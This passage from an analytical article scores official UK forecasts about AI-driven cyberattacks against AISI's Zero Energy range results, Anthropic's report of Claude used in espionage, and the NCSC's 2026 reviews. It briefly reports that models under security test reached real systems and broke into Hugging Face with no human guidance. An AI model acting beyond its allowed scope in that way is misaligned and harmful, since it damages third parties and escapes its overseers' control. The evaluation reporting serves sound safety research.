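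These forecasts are easier to score than Amodei's "substantial risk", because each likelihood phrase stands for a number. The events they predict are less clearly defined. "To 2027" could mean the start of that year or the end, and the NCSC didn't say whether an automated attack in a test would count, or only one by a real attacker.

Neither assessment contains a fitted curve, a benchmark score or a doubling time. The NCSC lists its sources as classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public information. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the May 2025 document, called it a declassified "intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. Both assessments are therefore expert judgement. Classified intelligence can reveal attackers' aims and tools, which benchmarks can't. But readers can't check the reasoning or see how fast the NCSC expected models to improve. A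 month before the second assessment, Dean used a fitted curve to predict hacking ability for December 2026, and models seem to have reached that level on time.

### "Not years, it is months"

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the alliance as saying, "The timeline is not years, it is months." If that is right, a two-year assessment, such as the NCSC's from 13 months earlier, can be out of date long before its period ends.

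The warning was probably a response to what models could already do, such as Mythos Preview's exploits that spring. It is a vague forecast, because the alliance didn't say what a transformation would look like or how many months it had in mind.

### A range that lasted one test

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its earlier ranges contained a weak route that the designers had planted for models to find. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has no planted route and follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

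AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. The times and costs in this table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
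| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI also saw models form hypotheses, run experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, none of which it had seen in its ranges before.

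GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the range, while GPT-6 Astra, released about three months later, always did. Success on a task with many steps can jump like this even if ability improves steadily. If AISI had finished building the range in July and tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the score of zero would have suggested that the range might remain unsolved for years.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the government hadn't expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The forecast could therefore have been off by a few weeks or by more than a year. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", which suggests the error was more than a few weeks. Nobody seems to have published the forecast before the test, or said whether it came from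 AISI's trend lines.

The time taken to build the test may explain part of the surprise. At AISI's last published doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that models can complete would slightly more than double in five months, so a test designed to be well beyond models' abilities can be only just hard enough by the time it is finished. Progress since April had been faster than that trend.

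### No defenders, no safeguards and a configuration error

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Those safeguards depend on OpenAI keeping control of the models. In AISI's earlier comparisons, openly downloadable models were four to ten months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, an open model might solve Zero Energy in the first half of 2027 or soon after, though open models may not repeat the largest jumps.

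Nobody was defending the network either. A real company might notice and shut out an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run. But the fastest run was short enough to fit into a single night, when a small company may have nobody watching.

The third limit is a configuration error in the range, which gave the models an unintended foothold inside the network. This weakens the claim that they defeated a hardened network. If every successful run depended on the error, the test shows that the models can take over an otherwise good network with one serious mistake, but provides little evidence about a network without one. That would still be worrying, because AISI and a specialist company made the mistake after five months of careful work, and most organisations put far less effort into their networks.

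The test also covered only one network. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably solve Zero Energy, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that well only about 5% of the time. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform on other networks.

AISI nevertheless described its findings as a conservative estimate and "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the new behaviour suggested abilities that the test hadn't fully drawn out. That is a reasonable claim about the models' skill, but attackers might do worse against real companies because defenders and safeguards would make the attack harder.

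AISI added that it had no evidence that progress in hacking would slow. But a range that one model always fails and the next two always solve is a poor measure of the rate of progress. The shorter times are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost 61% less.

OpenAI gives a model its highest rating for hacking, Critical, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical.

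Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and found that it could consistently exploit serious flaws but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true if Zero Energy, which had a configuration error and no defenders, was well protected but not fully hardened. The disagreement also matters for the NCSC's forecast, because OpenAI's second condition closely resembles the "fully automated, end-to-end advanced" attack that the NCSC had called unlikely.

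### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025, six months after the NCSC made that forecast, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude's output sometimes included false findings, so the attackers had to check it.

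This attack came close to what the NCSC had called unlikely, but skilled people were still involved. The NCSC had expected attackers to automate parts of their work, so the campaign fits its forecast, though probably few readers in May 2025 would have expected so much automation so soon.

The clearest cases of attacks that no person directed were accidents. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, several security tests went wrong when the models being tested, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, reached real systems. Most got in by basic means. The break-in at Hugging Face was more advanced because it relied on previously unknown flaws, and no human attacker chose the target or guided the models.

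Deliberate attacks changed more slowly. In September, three months after the Five Eyes warning, software companies were issuing fixes at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. The same was true at the start of November, when the NCSC published its annual review for the year to August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that most successful attacks still used familiar methods, such as known flaws and stolen passwords. The NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant, compared with 204 the year before and 89 the year before that, which doesn't look like steady growth driven by AI.

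On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were combining AI agents built for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Recent targets of such attacks include the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The NCSC gave no count, and some of the rise could come from investigators getting better at recognising AI's involvement.

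### Marking the official forecasts

| Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| January 2024: advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025 | Held |
| January 2024: AI almost certainly increases the number and impact of attacks within two years | Plausible, but nobody has separated AI's effect from other causes |
| May 2025: AI highly likely to matter most by helping people find and exploit flaws | Held so far |
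| May 2025: in the near term, only highly capable states can get AI's full benefit in advanced attacks | Failed for ability; holds in practice only while safeguards and access limits work |
| May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | Failed for ability; held so far for known criminals and states |
| June 2026: AI transforms attack and defence within months | Held for finding and fixing flaws; too early to judge for attacks |
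| November 2026: AI-powered malware highly likely in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 | Not yet due |
| November 2026: China and Russia highly likely to use AI routinely in hacking by 2028 | Not yet due |

The forecast about automation failed because, by the end of 2026, models had carried out advanced attacks from start to finish without human help, in AISI's range and at Hugging Face. A strict judge might still require a model to beat a network that people are actively defending.

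This failure alone can't show that the NCSC's judgement is poor. "Unlikely" means 25–35%, so if the agency uses the word accurately, events it calls unlikely should happen about three times in ten. A 30% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the event happens and a better score of 0.09 if it doesn't. In the same document, the NCSC said that technical surprise was likely.

Its reasoning about who would benefit has proved less accurate. Both assessments treated specialist training data and expertise as the main barriers to advanced use, which favoured rich states. But Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and a typical Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than $200. The remaining barrier is access to a model without its safeguards, which neither assessment treated as decisive.

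After Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks. The title of its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, is much more urgent than its wording in 2025. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. The NCSC had already said in its 2025 assessment that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between a flaw being announced and attackers first using it, which was then days.

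The forecasts for 2028 come from the annual review. A new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, also has forecasts for that year. The NCSC still expects AI mainly to strengthen existing methods rather than find entirely new flaws, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). It also thinks defenders keep a structural advantage because they control their own networks, though one of its senior officials argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely for now.

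A ransomware attack that cuts off power or water would be obvious, but it might be unclear whether AI powered the malware. The NCSC may be one of the few organisations with enough evidence to tell, so it could end up judging its own forecast.
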